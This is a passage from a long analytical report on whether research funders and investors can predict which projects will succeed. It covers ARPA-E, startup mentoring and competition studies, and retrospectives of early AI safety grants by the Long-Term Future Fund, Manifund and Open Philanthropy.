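The study also measured outcomes too early. The longest-running projects had started only six years before it ended, while the National Academies found that several data storage technologies took 40 years or more to prove transformational. Directors who accept more risk may produce more failures and more great successes, with the same average. The study couldn't detect this because it covered only 165 projects and measured outcomes as common as a publication.

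In a larger set of 2,335 full applications, the National Academies classed 49 percent of the selected projects as ones that a ranking by score would have excluded. That share ranged from about 30 to 91 percent across programmes, so some directors evidently used their discretion much more than others. The committee thought too few projects had been completed for a regression on outcomes, yet it concluded that there was "strong and consistent evidence" that the process could yield results at least as good as a process with less discretion. Its data don't support such a confident statement. The assessment also isn't an independent check on Goldstein and Kearney, because they did its analysis as consultants.

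The National Academies also cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that employees whom managers hired despite lower test scores didn't stay as long as those with higher scores. Hiring managers and program directors do very different jobs, but the finding shows that experienced people can do worse when they overrule a score.

### The start-ups ARPA-E funded

Comparing funded start-ups with outside firms avoids some of these problems, and start-ups resemble young research organizations more than university projects do. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,287 young American clean-technology firms, including 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The ARPA-E start-ups later filed patents at about twice the rate (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times) of firms that matched them in age, field,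 earlier patents and earlier venture capital. Start-ups with grants from another office of the Department of Energy had no such advantage, so money alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The ARPA-E start-ups had no clear business advantage over similar firms. They were no more likely to survive or to be sold or listed on a stock market, and they raised somewhere between 0.7 and 5.1 times as much venture capital. With 25 firms, the study could easily have missed a large benefit. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* also reported an ARPA-E spokesperson's objection that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had funded.

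ARPA-E's rejected applicants did much worse than its grantees, and raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as similar firms that hadn't applied. This may reflect good selection, especially since the agency had publicly encouraged these applicants, but they may also have been unusually short of money, because they had agreed to let ARPA-E advertise their projects to other backers. They were also weaker to begin with. Only 18 percent had raised venture capital before 2010, compared with 56 percent of the grantees, and controls for such differences may not capture all of them.

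Goldstein and colleagues say they can't separate the directors' skill in choosing firms from the effect of the grants. A director could have raised the patent count just by encouraging firms to file, since ARPA-E likes to publicize its patents.

### Is the advantage in choosing or in managing?

ARPA-E's directors rated each project green, yellow or red every quarter. Of these ratings, 55 percent were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A project rated red had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out what it had learned and whether the target had been too ambitious, and might then change the target. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed.

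Directors rarely stopped projects. The National Academies reports that 25 of 440 completed projects were terminated early, but elsewhere gives the number of completed projects as 234, so directors stopped either 6 or 11 percent. Even if they stopped 11 percent, each halfway through, the agency would have saved only about 5 percent of its spending. On average, directors added $0.2 million and half a year to a project.

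Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that directors' changes to project budgets and timelines responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests that directors could identify projects that were going badly, but it doesn't prove it, because a cut can itself disrupt a project and the same director often judged the progress and decided on the cut.

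About 70 percent of projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no link between these changes and early termination or final ratings. If the advantage came from one director's deep understanding of the projects they had chosen, those projects should have done worse after that director left. Projects that changed director were more likely to lead to a patent application. That may be because extended projects had more time both to change director and to produce an application, since the analysis controlled only for planned length. The results are mild evidence that a capable successor can manage a project well without having chosen it.

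Close management isn't always better than leaving researchers alone. Azoulay and colleagues point to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets the scientists it funds choose and change their research directions. Those scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified ones whose NIH grants had predefined aims. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that giving programme managers discretion to choose projects works best when they also manage those projects actively, but nobody had tested this when they wrote. A funder could test it by letting its grantmakers choose projects and then closely managing a random half of them.

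### What staged funding offers a funder who predicts poorly

A funder who can't tell which groups will succeed can give small grants first and larger ones once there are early results. This helps only if the early results are informative enough. Suppose the funder in the earlier example, with 100 applicants and money for ten full grants, can predict value only weakly (r = 0.2). If it gives full grants to its ten favorites, it captures 16 percent of the applicants' total value. If it instead gives its 40 favorites pilot grants, each a tenth the size of a full grant, it has enough left for six full grants, which it awards based only on the pilot results.

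If those results correlate with value at 0.5, the six groups account for about 20 percent of the total value, more than the original ten. If the correlation is 0.3, they account for about 14 percent, and the funder would have done better to skip the pilots. The break-even correlation is just under 0.4. These figures assume that a group produces nothing of value on a pilot grant alone and that the errors in the two rounds are unrelated.

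To get this benefit, the funder has to turn down 34 of the 40 groups after their pilots, which is far harsher than anything ARPA-E did. Grantmakers who have spent a year advising a team may find it hard to turn that team down. The funder could set the number of full grants in advance, or ask someone who didn't choose the pilots to make the second decision.

Pilots work better for projects than for whole organizations. A university team can try an idea for a year and go back to its other work, but a researcher who leaves a permanent job for a new institute needs funding assured for more than a year. If only people with no secure job to give up accept pilot grants, the funder will worsen its applicant pool. It could instead guarantee salaries for two or three years and make only expansion depend on results.

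The milestones also have to measure progress toward the goal. Azoulay and colleagues think the DARPA model suits missions with quantifiable goals, and doubt that it would suit an attempt to understand the human brain, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand. Progress toward a theory of why neural networks behave safely is hard to measure for the same reason. Part of Resolution's grant has conditions on hiring and computing. A better milestone might be a proof that covers a specified class of networks, or a prediction about a trained model that an outside team can check. Goldstein warned in a University of Cambridge announcement of the start-up study that the ARPA model is not "a one-size-fits-all solution" and that there was no evidence it would work well for general science.

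Even with good milestones, early progress can mislead funders. Magnetic tape improved slowly for decades and seemed to have leveled off before it overtook print in information stored per dollar. Punch cards also improved but never caught up. A strict funder in the 1980s might have stopped work on tape, and a lenient one might have kept funding punch cards. A funder of alignment theory could lower this risk by asking, before ending a group's funding, whether the group has found a reason its approach can't work or has only been slow.

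Managing grants this closely takes staff. ARPA-E had about 15 program directors for an annual budget of roughly $280 million, or $19 million each, and contractors and commercialization advisers helped them. An alignment grantmaker handles about two to three times as much, based on the earlier estimate of $30 million to $60 million. A funder that wants to make up for weak predictions with close management would have to hire more grantmakers first, or stage only its largest and most uncertain grants.

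## Can investors tell which start-ups will succeed?

Venture investors face much the same task as a funder of young alignment organizations. They back new teams on little evidence and hope that a few great successes will pay for many failures. *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) cites figures showing that 55 percent of American start-ups that raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6 percent with the highest returns produced half of total returns. It also cites figures showing that nearly three-quarters of founders with venture backing since 1987 made nothing when they left their company, while 2.3 percent made more than $100 million.

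The comparison has limits. Investors eventually find out what a company was worth from whether anyone buys it, but no market will price alignment theorems. Investors also give the companies they choose money, advice and contacts, so a good record partly reflects that help as well as skill at choosing.

That makes investors' own ratings hard to learn from. Scott and colleagues mention two studies in which venture capitalists' and individual investors' ratings at the time of funding correlated only weakly with later performance. Both studies covered only funded companies, so range restriction could explain much of why the correlations were weak. The most informative studies use judgments that barely affected the ventures, or measure the effect of the funding separately.

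### Mentors at MIT

MIT's Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to students, alumni and staff who want to start a company. When a venture joins, a staff member writes a short summary in plain language and sends it to all the mentors, on average 144 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each mentor decides independently whether to offer help, before meeting the founders and while knowing very little about them. A typical mentor offers to help fewer than one venture in twenty. The service picks only two to four mentors for each venture and never tells the founders how many offered, so a popular venture gets little extra help.

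Scott and colleagues followed 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012. By summer 2014, 22 percent had reached regular sales. When the share of mentors offering help was one standard deviation higher (2.7 percentage points), the chance of reaching sales was 5.4 points higher. The difference was 3.8 points after they adjusted for the venture's industry and stage, the founder's position at MIT and contact with mentors. The difference was similar among 259 ventures that hardly met any mentors, so better mentoring probably doesn't explain it.

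A difference of 5.4 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. If ventures' underlying success follows a bell curve, and a venture reaches sales when its success passes a threshold, the correlation with underlying success is about 0.18, close to the 0.2 in the earlier example of 100 applicants. Whether a venture had already formed a legal company, which the service recorded at the start, was a much better predictor. Ventures that had done so were 32 points more likely to reach sales than otherwise similar ones, presumably because they were further along and their founders were more committed.

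The mentors' forecast was this weak even though it combined more than a hundred opinions. If mentors had offered help at random, the share offering it would still have varied across ventures, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 2.7, which implies that the combined opinion had a reliability of roughly 0.6. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of a single mentor's answer was only about 0.01, so one mentor's enthusiasm was almost no evidence in a venture's favor. An answer that is nearly always no can't contain much information, and the mentors were choosing what they wanted to work on, which isn't quite the same as predicting what would succeed.

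Ventures in the bottom three-fifths of their industry for mentor interest did about equally well, and only the top two-fifths did better. The Danish grant reviewers showed the opposite pattern, as their objections were more accurate than their praise. But MIT's summaries described every venture positively, so mentors had few flaws to find. Among the roughly 120 ventures that raised money from professional investors, mentor interest didn't predict sales at all, perhaps because those ventures were more alike.

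### Are some industries easier to predict?

The relationship was strongest in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, where companies depend heavily on research. In these industries, each additional percentage point of mentor interest was associated with a 2.1-point higher chance of reaching sales, compared with 0.9 points in other industries, which were mostly consumer products, websites and software. Within the research-intensive industries, the increase was largest, at 4.5 points, for ventures that grew out of academic research.

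*Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, the published version of the study, covers 537 ventures and concludes that experts can screen hardware, energy and medical ventures effectively, but not consumer and software ventures. Scott and colleagues suggest that this is because a company built around a patent or a laboratory result usually ends up selling something close to what the mentors read about. A software start-up can quickly drop its idea and try another, so an opinion of the original idea soon becomes irrelevant.

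The estimates in the 2015 version don't support such a sharp distinction. The gap between 2.1 and 0.9 is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so it could easily be due to chance. Mentors may have had some ability to judge software ventures too.

Knowing the industry didn't seem to help. In the research-intensive industries, interest from mentors who had worked mainly in the venture's industry was unrelated to sales, while interest from the other mentors predicted sales well. But there were nearly four times as many of these other mentors, which made their combined opinion more reliable. When Scott and colleagues instead grouped mentors by whether they had any experience in the industry, the two groups were about equal in size and no longer clearly differed in how well their interest predicted sales.

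Subject knowledge did help the Danish grant reviewers, but they read research proposals. The mentors read a paragraph without technical terms, and it was rarely in doubt whether the technology would work, so a specialist had little to check.

### Analysts at a Canadian inventors' programme

Analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, examined each idea much more closely. For about US$185 in 1995, an analyst spent five to seven hours rating an invention on 37 points, including its likely profitability, the risk in developing it and how well the inventor could protect it legally. After a group discussion, the idea received a grade from A (recommended for development) to E (inventor strongly advised to stop). *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the grades with inventors' later answers about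 whether they had ever sold the product.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–93 | Share sold | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

The grades also predicted profit among the inventions that reached the market. The median return was 26 percent for those graded A or B, −13 percent for C and −29 percent for D.

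If grades A to C count as forecasts of success, the forecasts for 1989–93 correlate with the outcomes at 0.38. The correlation for the later period works out at only about 0.15, partly because the analysts had almost stopped giving A's and E's. Åstebro and Koehler write that the analysts remained accurate, since they classified 81 percent of the later ideas correctly, compared with 79 percent of the earlier ones. But predicting that every later idea would fail would have been right 91 percent of the time.

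Unlike the founders at MIT, the inventors knew what the experts thought. The analysts advised nearly three-quarters of the inventors in the earlier period against continuing, and some may have sold nothing because they took the advice. Åstebro and Koehler cite a separate analysis that found this effect to be fairly small.

The analysts usually gave an idea a D or an E if it had one critical flaw, and otherwise roughly added up its ratings. Åstebro and Elhedhli, in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, imitated this rule with a formula that counts an idea's good and bad ratings separately. The formula reproduced about 92 percent of the experts' correct forecasts and predicted 86 percent of outcomes in a later sample. The 86 percent isn't impressive if about nine in ten ideas failed, as they did in Åstebro and Koehler's data, because predicting failure every time would then be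 right about 90 percent of the time. But the close match with the experts suggests that once somebody has rated an idea point by point, a simple count can replace most of the judgment that remains.

Professional investors may benefit even more from such a rule. Åstebro and Koehler describe an earlier study of 51 experienced venture capitalists, whose average accuracy in judging early-stage projects ranged from 17 to 40 percent. A model that gave equal weight to each piece of information they used was right 60 percent of the time.

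Åstebro and Koehler also conclude that the Canadian analysts ranked ideas well but were too optimistic. Of the 148 ideas graded A to C in the earlier period, 103 never sold. They attribute the optimism to the analysts comparing each idea with a few similar past cases instead of considering how often ideas succeed in general. However, the analysts never stated probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler inferred them from the grades, and counted even a C, which meant only modest expected returns, as a forecast of success. The senior analyst had also guessed, before seeing the programme's success rate, that it was below 10 percent, which was about right.

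### Judges in a Nigerian competition

The most discouraging result comes from YouWiN!, a business-plan competition in Nigeria that attracted nearly 24,000 applications in 2011. After an initial screening and a four-day course, 4,517 applicants submitted business plans, which averaged 13,000 words. Twenty trained judges with knowledge of Nigerian business scored the plans out of 100 without knowing who had written them, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The competition awarded 1,200 grants averaging almost $50,000, giving 480 to applicants chosen by score and 720 to applicants drawn at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

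*Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone) compared the scores with the results of more than 2,100 applicants three years later. It analysed winners and non-winners separately so that the grants wouldn't distort the comparison. The scores didn't predict survival, sales or profits in either group. Winners with higher scores employed slightly more people, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for grant size.

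The judges had real differences to detect. Among winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile earned 100 times as much profit as one at the 10th. An earlier analysis of the random draw had shown that the money also made a large difference. After three years, about 94 percent of the winners were running a business, compared with 58 percent of the others.

Range restriction probably weakened the relationship, because only the best quarter of applicants passed the initial screening. But scores among those who passed still ranged from 2 to 91, and even the lowest-scoring non-winners did no worse than the others. The judges' marks may also have been unreliable. An independent team re-marked 204 plans and its average was within 0.4 points of the original, but the two teams could still have ranked the plans quite differently.

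Information about the founders was somewhat more useful than the plans. A guess that every non-winner would be in business after three years would have been right 59 percent of the time. Predictions based on a short test of abstract reasoning were right 67 percent of the time, and machine-learning methods with 566 variables to choose from did no better. However, the founders took the test after the competition had ended, and founders' ability didn't reliably predict how the winners' firms would perform.

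McKenzie and Sansone also tested whether anyone could identify the most successful firms. The judges' top tenth included 13 to 16 percent of the firms that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. The top tenths chosen by the reasoning test and the statistical models typically included about 20 percent. Among non-winners, the judges' favorites earned twice as much profit as firms chosen at random, and the firms ranked highest by the test and the better models earned three to four times as much. But among winners, the judges' favorites earned less than firms chosen at random. Each of these groups contained only about 21 firms, so one or two very profitable firms could change the result.

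The judges in Nigeria had far more to read than the mentors at MIT, but were worse at predicting which start-ups would succeed. One possible reason is that each plan apparently had a single judge, while MIT combined the opinions of more than a hundred mentors.

### Officials who couldn't rank but made useful grants

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. In each competition, an official ranks about ten firms, using reviews by three outside experts, without knowing how many will win. A separate office then sets the number of awards, which averages 1.7. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, used this arrangement to separate the effect of the grant from the skill of the officials. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so a jump in results at the cut-off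 shows the effect of the grant. If higher-ranked firms did better than lower-ranked firms with the same award status, that would show that the officials could tell better firms from worse ones.

A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. But Howell found officials' rankings of applicants "uninformative about outcomes" after accounting for which firms won grants. The officials may still have been able to reject hopeless applications, since the office that sets the number of awards considers how many applicants are good enough to fund.

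Howell concluded that the grants probably didn't work as a seal of approval, because investors have no reason to trust a ranking that doesn't predict success. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists Howell interviewed agreed. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also considers the seal-of-approval explanation unlikely. Firms seem to have used the money to test their technology, and the results then persuaded investors.

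*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) reports that a first-stage grant increased a firm's later citation-weighted patents by about 250 percent and its number of employees by 19 percent. Both effects were larger for younger firms. Each grant a firm had already won reduced the effect on patents by 20 percent.

Second-stage grants, worth up to $1 million, produced much less per dollar. In the 2014 analysis, just over half of the firms that had raised venture capital after their first grant didn't apply for a second. A funder that makes small grants first and larger ones later may run into the same problem, because some of the strongest groups will have found money elsewhere by the second round.

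### The founders or the idea?

Investors disagree about whether to bet on the founders or on the idea. Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws tested which of these attracts investors. They sent investors emails about real start-ups that were raising money, and randomly varied whether each email showed information about the founders, the company's progress or its existing investors. On average, investors showed more interest when they learned that the founders had strong backgrounds, while the other information made no clear difference. This doesn't prove that start-ups with such founders did better.

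Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg studied 50 companies from their early business plans until after they had gone public. According to Scott and colleagues' summary, the companies' intellectual property stayed fairly stable while their managers changed. All 50 companies had succeeded well enough to go public, so the study can't show what distinguishes successes from failures, although people sometimes cite it as an argument for betting on the idea. Unsuccessful companies may stick to their ideas just as firmly. The changes in management also don't show that founders are unimportant, since a company may replace its managers because good management matters so much.

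The two studies also covered different kinds of companies. Of the 21 start-ups in the email experiment, 18 were in information technology, while half of Kaplan and colleagues' companies were in biotechnology, telecommunications or health care. Scott and colleagues suggest that research-based companies form around intellectual property and software companies around people. If so, investors should give more weight to the idea in biotechnology and to the founders in software.

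The results from MIT fit this explanation, but they don't test it properly. The mentors had little information about the founders, so the study can't show whether knowing more would have improved their forecasts for software. The Nigerian founders' reasoning scores predicted results better than the judges' opinions of their plans, but mainly among firms that received no grant, and a funder is more interested in how founders will do with the money.

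### Do successful investors stay successful?

If some investors are good at picking companies, their success should last. Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found that it does to some extent. Each additional company that went public among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted that its later investments would go public at a rate up to 8 percent higher, although this advantage faded over time.

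Venture capital firms whose first investments succeed tend to do better on later ones too. "The Persistent Effect of Initial Success" concludes that this probably has more to do with access than with judgment. Early successes came largely from investing in the right industries and places at the right time, and firms that had done this once were no better at doing it again. But success did get them into later funding rounds and larger groups of investors. Good founders can choose whose money to take, and many prefer an investor with a good reputation.

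Luck can also create a reputation. Suppose every investment has a one-in-five chance of success. Of 100 venture firms with no skill, about 12 will have at least four successes among their first ten investments, and may then attract better founders than the other 88.

The same could happen in alignment. A regrantor who backs a group that later becomes famous will probably hear from more good founders. A donor might reasonably give that regrantor more money, because access to good founders is valuable however the regrantor got it. But the regrantor's record would be weak evidence that they can rank ten applications that every funder has received. Having several grantmakers score the same applications would measure judgment separately from access.

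### What carries over to a research nonprofit

A young alignment organization with a specific method resembles MIT's research-based ventures. If a group plans to extend one technique to larger networks, a reader can assess the technique, and the group will probably still be working on it in two years. Resolution's portfolio is harder to judge this way because the group can drop some research bets and add others. An opinion of such a group's current plan may soon be as irrelevant as one of a software start-up's first idea, so the funder has to rely more on what it knows about the people.

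The studies measured whether businesses sold products, made profits or attracted capital, all of which people with business experience have seen many times. Nobody has comparable experience of research that made advanced AI safer. A judge of alignment proposals might therefore do worse than MIT's mentors, even with the same ability and more to read. The closest parallel to a sale is an AI developer's decision to use a group's method, and a funder could ask people who work at AI companies to predict whether that will happen.

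A funder could easily copy MIT's use of many brief opinions. It could remove the names from a one-page summary, send it to 40 researchers and ask each for a score, which would be more informative than a yes or no. But one page wouldn't give specialists enough detail to find a flaw in the mathematics, so the funder would still need a few of them to read the full plan.

The Canadian programme suggests that grantmakers could rate a proposal point by point before forming an overall view when writing recommendations. They could also write down how often comparable groups succeed before reading about the one applying. This second step would be harder in alignment than in Waterloo, where evaluators could have calculated a success rate from thousands of earlier inventions.

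The Department of Energy's results strengthen the case for pilot grants, because small first grants helped firms even though officials couldn't rank the firms. But the energy firms then had to convince venture capitalists, who were risking their own investors' money and hadn't chosen the firms for the first grant. An alignment group may have to convince only the foundation that paid for its pilot.

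## What became of early grants for AI safety work?

Few people have checked what early AI safety grants achieved. The most systematic attempt by an outsider covers 23 grants. Other evidence comes from funders' reviews of their own grants, statistics on one funder's forecasts, and programmes that train researchers. These programmes have data on far more people than any funder has on organizations.

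### An outsider's verdict on 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to speculative projects, many of them run by one person. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews what became of the grants from November 2018 and April 2019, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each grant on Google and two online forums, contacted few people, and judged the results against expectations.

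| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent) met or beat expectations. Among the 17 that Sempere could judge, the share is 65 percent. If the other six, which were too obscure to judge, had all gone well, it would be 74 percent. Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. With those five included, the true share could be anywhere from 39 to 79 percent. Sempere mentions a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which doesn't match the count, although the 11 successful grants received 41 percent of the money.

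The six obscure grants matter because they took up more than a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of visible results as failure, but follow-up showed that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Meeting expectations is also a loose standard. One of the two verdicts Sempere published is on Robert Miles, who got $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether viewers go on to do anything. The other verdict is on a community hub in Moscow, which Sempere rated as successful as expected, based largely on its organizer's own account. Neither grantee was a research organization, and the verdicts don't measure research value.

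Sempere's most useful observation for a funder looking for early signals is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for "seem to have done significantly better". Sempere gives no counts, and 17 grants are too few to establish much. If seven of nine experienced grantees had succeeded and four of the eight others, a gap at least that wide would still arise by chance about one time in four. Sempere presumably also knew who was experienced when grading the results, and experienced people tend to leave more traces online, which makes their successes easier to find. Someone who was already doing the work unpaid might have continued without the grant, so a higher success rate doesn't show that the money made more difference.

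The fund gave a studio $100,000 for a video game about the stop-button problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. The studio had relevant experience, having already released a city-building game, but *Review of past grants* found no concrete results from the grant. A manager of the fund replied that speculative grants like this had rarely worked out, and that the fund had made this one when money was plentiful and its standards were lower.

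### The evaluations that didn't follow

The same manager agreed that the fund should publish more retrospectives. The fund had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results. In 2023, its managers had said that they were evaluating past grants, especially those that paid people to learn new skills, and expected to publish the findings eventually. No grant-by-grant review like Sempere's seems to have appeared since. *Effective Altruism Funds* reports that Giving What We Can evaluated the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations to donors, but that evaluation judged the fund as a whole.

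The Long-Term Future Fund's public write-ups gave reasons for its grants. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), for example, cites one applicant's past work and recommendations from several people the fund's managers trusted, and an academic's good impression of another applicant. An evaluator could count how often each kind of reason preceded a success. Outsiders can't use Sempere's verdicts to do this, because Sempere kept most of them private to spare the grantees distress. Later, from January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish any reports on their grants.

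The fund also rated applications numerically, and a shortage of money created two ways to test whether the ratings predicted results. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its bar so that 28 percent of its earlier grants that year would have missed it. If the ratings were at all predictive, those grants should have turned out worse than the rest. In mid-2023, the fund put on hold the lowest-rated 40 percent or so of the grants above its new bar. Those applicants could be compared with the slightly higher-rated ones who got their money promptly.

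It may now be too late for the fund to do this itself. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers decided to step back, and that they closed it because donors had trusted them in particular. The successor, which EA Funds launched in August 2026 with a full-time team, also aims to make early, fast grants and to tolerate failure.

### What Manifund's regrantors knew

Manifund has reviewed its own regranting record twice. Richardson, who had recently joined the platform, wrote the 2025 review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, and described the opinions in it as low-confidence. For the 2026 review, Manifund asked an AI model to rank its past regrants in hindsight and picked most of the review's examples from the top of that ranking.

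| Recipient | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 in 2023 | Merged into Resolution in 2026 |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 in 2023 | Dropped its original idea for a game and built tools for examining neural networks, which DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| Joseph Bloom, independent researcher | $25,000 in 2023 | Released a widely used software library and now leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute |
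| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | Grew from 8 people to about 40 and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release |
| Robert Long, AI consciousness researcher | $7,200 in 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| WMDP, a test of models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000 in 2024 | Became the standard test in research on making models forget such knowledge |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | About $38,000 in 2023–24 | Went from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |

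The regrantors often knew things a stranger reading the application wouldn't. Of the four who backed Timaeus, Evan Hubinger had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS, and Ryan Kidd helps run MATS. Other evidence was public. The team had experience in machine learning research and had organized a conference on its subject, and the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth had endorsed its agenda.

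In Long's case, Joel Becker knew of an expert with good contacts at AI companies who was hesitating to ask them for a desk and access to their models. The $7,200 grant let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. The Apollo regrantors relied less on private knowledge, since Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already given Apollo about $2 million. Manifund finds this success less exciting for that reason.

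Neuronpedia started as a game but succeeded with the tools that replaced it. A regrantor who had carefully assessed the game would have learned little about those tools, just as early opinions of software start-ups soon become irrelevant. But with a grant of $2,500, a regrantor who was wrong about the plan would have lost very little money.

The Timaeus regrant had a test of success that didn't depend on fundraising. The grant was meant to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, was worth pursuing. Richardson concludes that it was, citing numerous papers and evidence for the abrupt changes during training that the theory predicts. But Richardson admits to being poorly placed to judge the research, and worked for the platform that funded it.

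### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund (2026) also calculated what the Timaeus regrant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, most of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its people make up roughly half of Resolution's founding team, but Manifund conservatively credits it with only 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million. The return is then

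$32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting so far.

The calculation treats all donations in one year as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its "impact equity" every year. The second assumption makes the amounts raised comparable, because a start-up that sells the same share of itself for 53 times as much money is worth 53 times as much.

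However, each time a start-up sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the early stake would have shrunk to 0.8³, or 51 percent, of its original size. Manifund leaves out this dilution. The result also depends on how much credit Timaeus gets and on whether one counts the conditional $52 million of Resolution's grant.

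| Version of the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Counting only the $108 million base grant | 36 times | just under $5.2 million |
| Crediting Timaeus with 10 percent | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Selling 20 percent of Timaeus every year | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| All three changes | 9 times | $1.3 million |

Any one of these changes makes the regrant worth less than the whole regranting budget. Coefficient Giving's grant is also a cost, because someone will spend the money on research. If it were a return, even a ninefold one would be excellent. A start-up investor who sells shares gets the money back whatever happens to the company afterward. But if Resolution spends $160 million and learns nothing useful, the donors will have lost their money, and the calculation will still show that Timaeus grew 53-fold.

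The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. Hoogland says the regrant let the team start months earlier and, because it was public, probably helped persuade other funders. Manifund's contribution may therefore have been a few months' head start and some credibility. Manifund argues that months can matter a great deal, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead when it automates AI research. That is a reasonable argument for quick grants, but the 53-fold figure doesn't measure speed. It groups all 2023 funding together, so it assigns the Survival and Flourishing Fund's later money the same return as the earlier regrants.

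Other programmes can claim credit for the same successes. In an alumni survey by MATS, one respondent wrote that MATS had probably brought Timaeus's agenda forward by more than a year, and another that Apollo would not exist without it. An Apollo employee commenting on *Funding case AI Safety Camp* credits the camp with bringing them into the field, and counts five colleagues among its alumni. All of these claims could be true, since a group may need several kinds of help to get started. But a donor who added up the value each programme claims would count the same research several times.

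In the discussion of Manifund's calculation, one reader proposed that a large funder who backs a group should repay the small funder who backed it first. Small funders would then have no reason to hold back when they expect a larger one to step in. But they would be rewarded for predicting what a large funder such as Coefficient Giving will back, whether or not that funder is right.

### Why the failures have to be counted too

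Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme, because most of the benefit of giving comes from a few grants. Those successes might prove the programme's value, but they can't show which early signals identified the best grants.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, 80 of them to people its staff already know. Ten percent of the grants in each group succeed, so knowing the applicant doesn't help predict success. The funder's list of successes will contain eight acquaintances and two strangers, and a reader who sees only that list could conclude that personal knowledge is the key to good grantmaking. The reader would also need to see the failures, 72 acquaintances and 18 strangers, to learn that both groups succeeded at the same rate.

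For the same reason, the fact that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland doesn't show that mentors pick well. An evaluator would also need to know how many of the people regrantors had mentored produced little, and how people without such a connection did. Manifund's public dashboard lists every regrant, so an evaluator could find this out. They would have to record the reasons for each regrant before looking up its result, because signs of promise are easy to find in an application once one knows the grant succeeded.

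Manifund advises donors to favor the funders whose past grants have earned the best returns. But one grant is so much larger than all the others that ranking funders this way would mostly show who happened to back Timaeus in 2023.

### How well Open Philanthropy's staff predicted their grants

The forecasts that Open Philanthropy's grant investigators write down avoid some of these problems, because the wrong ones stay on record. An investigator might give a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 forecasts that staff had scored as true or false by March 2022. The forecasts covered all the foundation's causes, including farm animal welfare and vaccines as well as AI safety.

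The staff were fairly well calibrated overall. Prieto reports that they were overconfident when they were more than 90 percent sure, since only slightly more than half of those predictions came true, but they made just eight of them.

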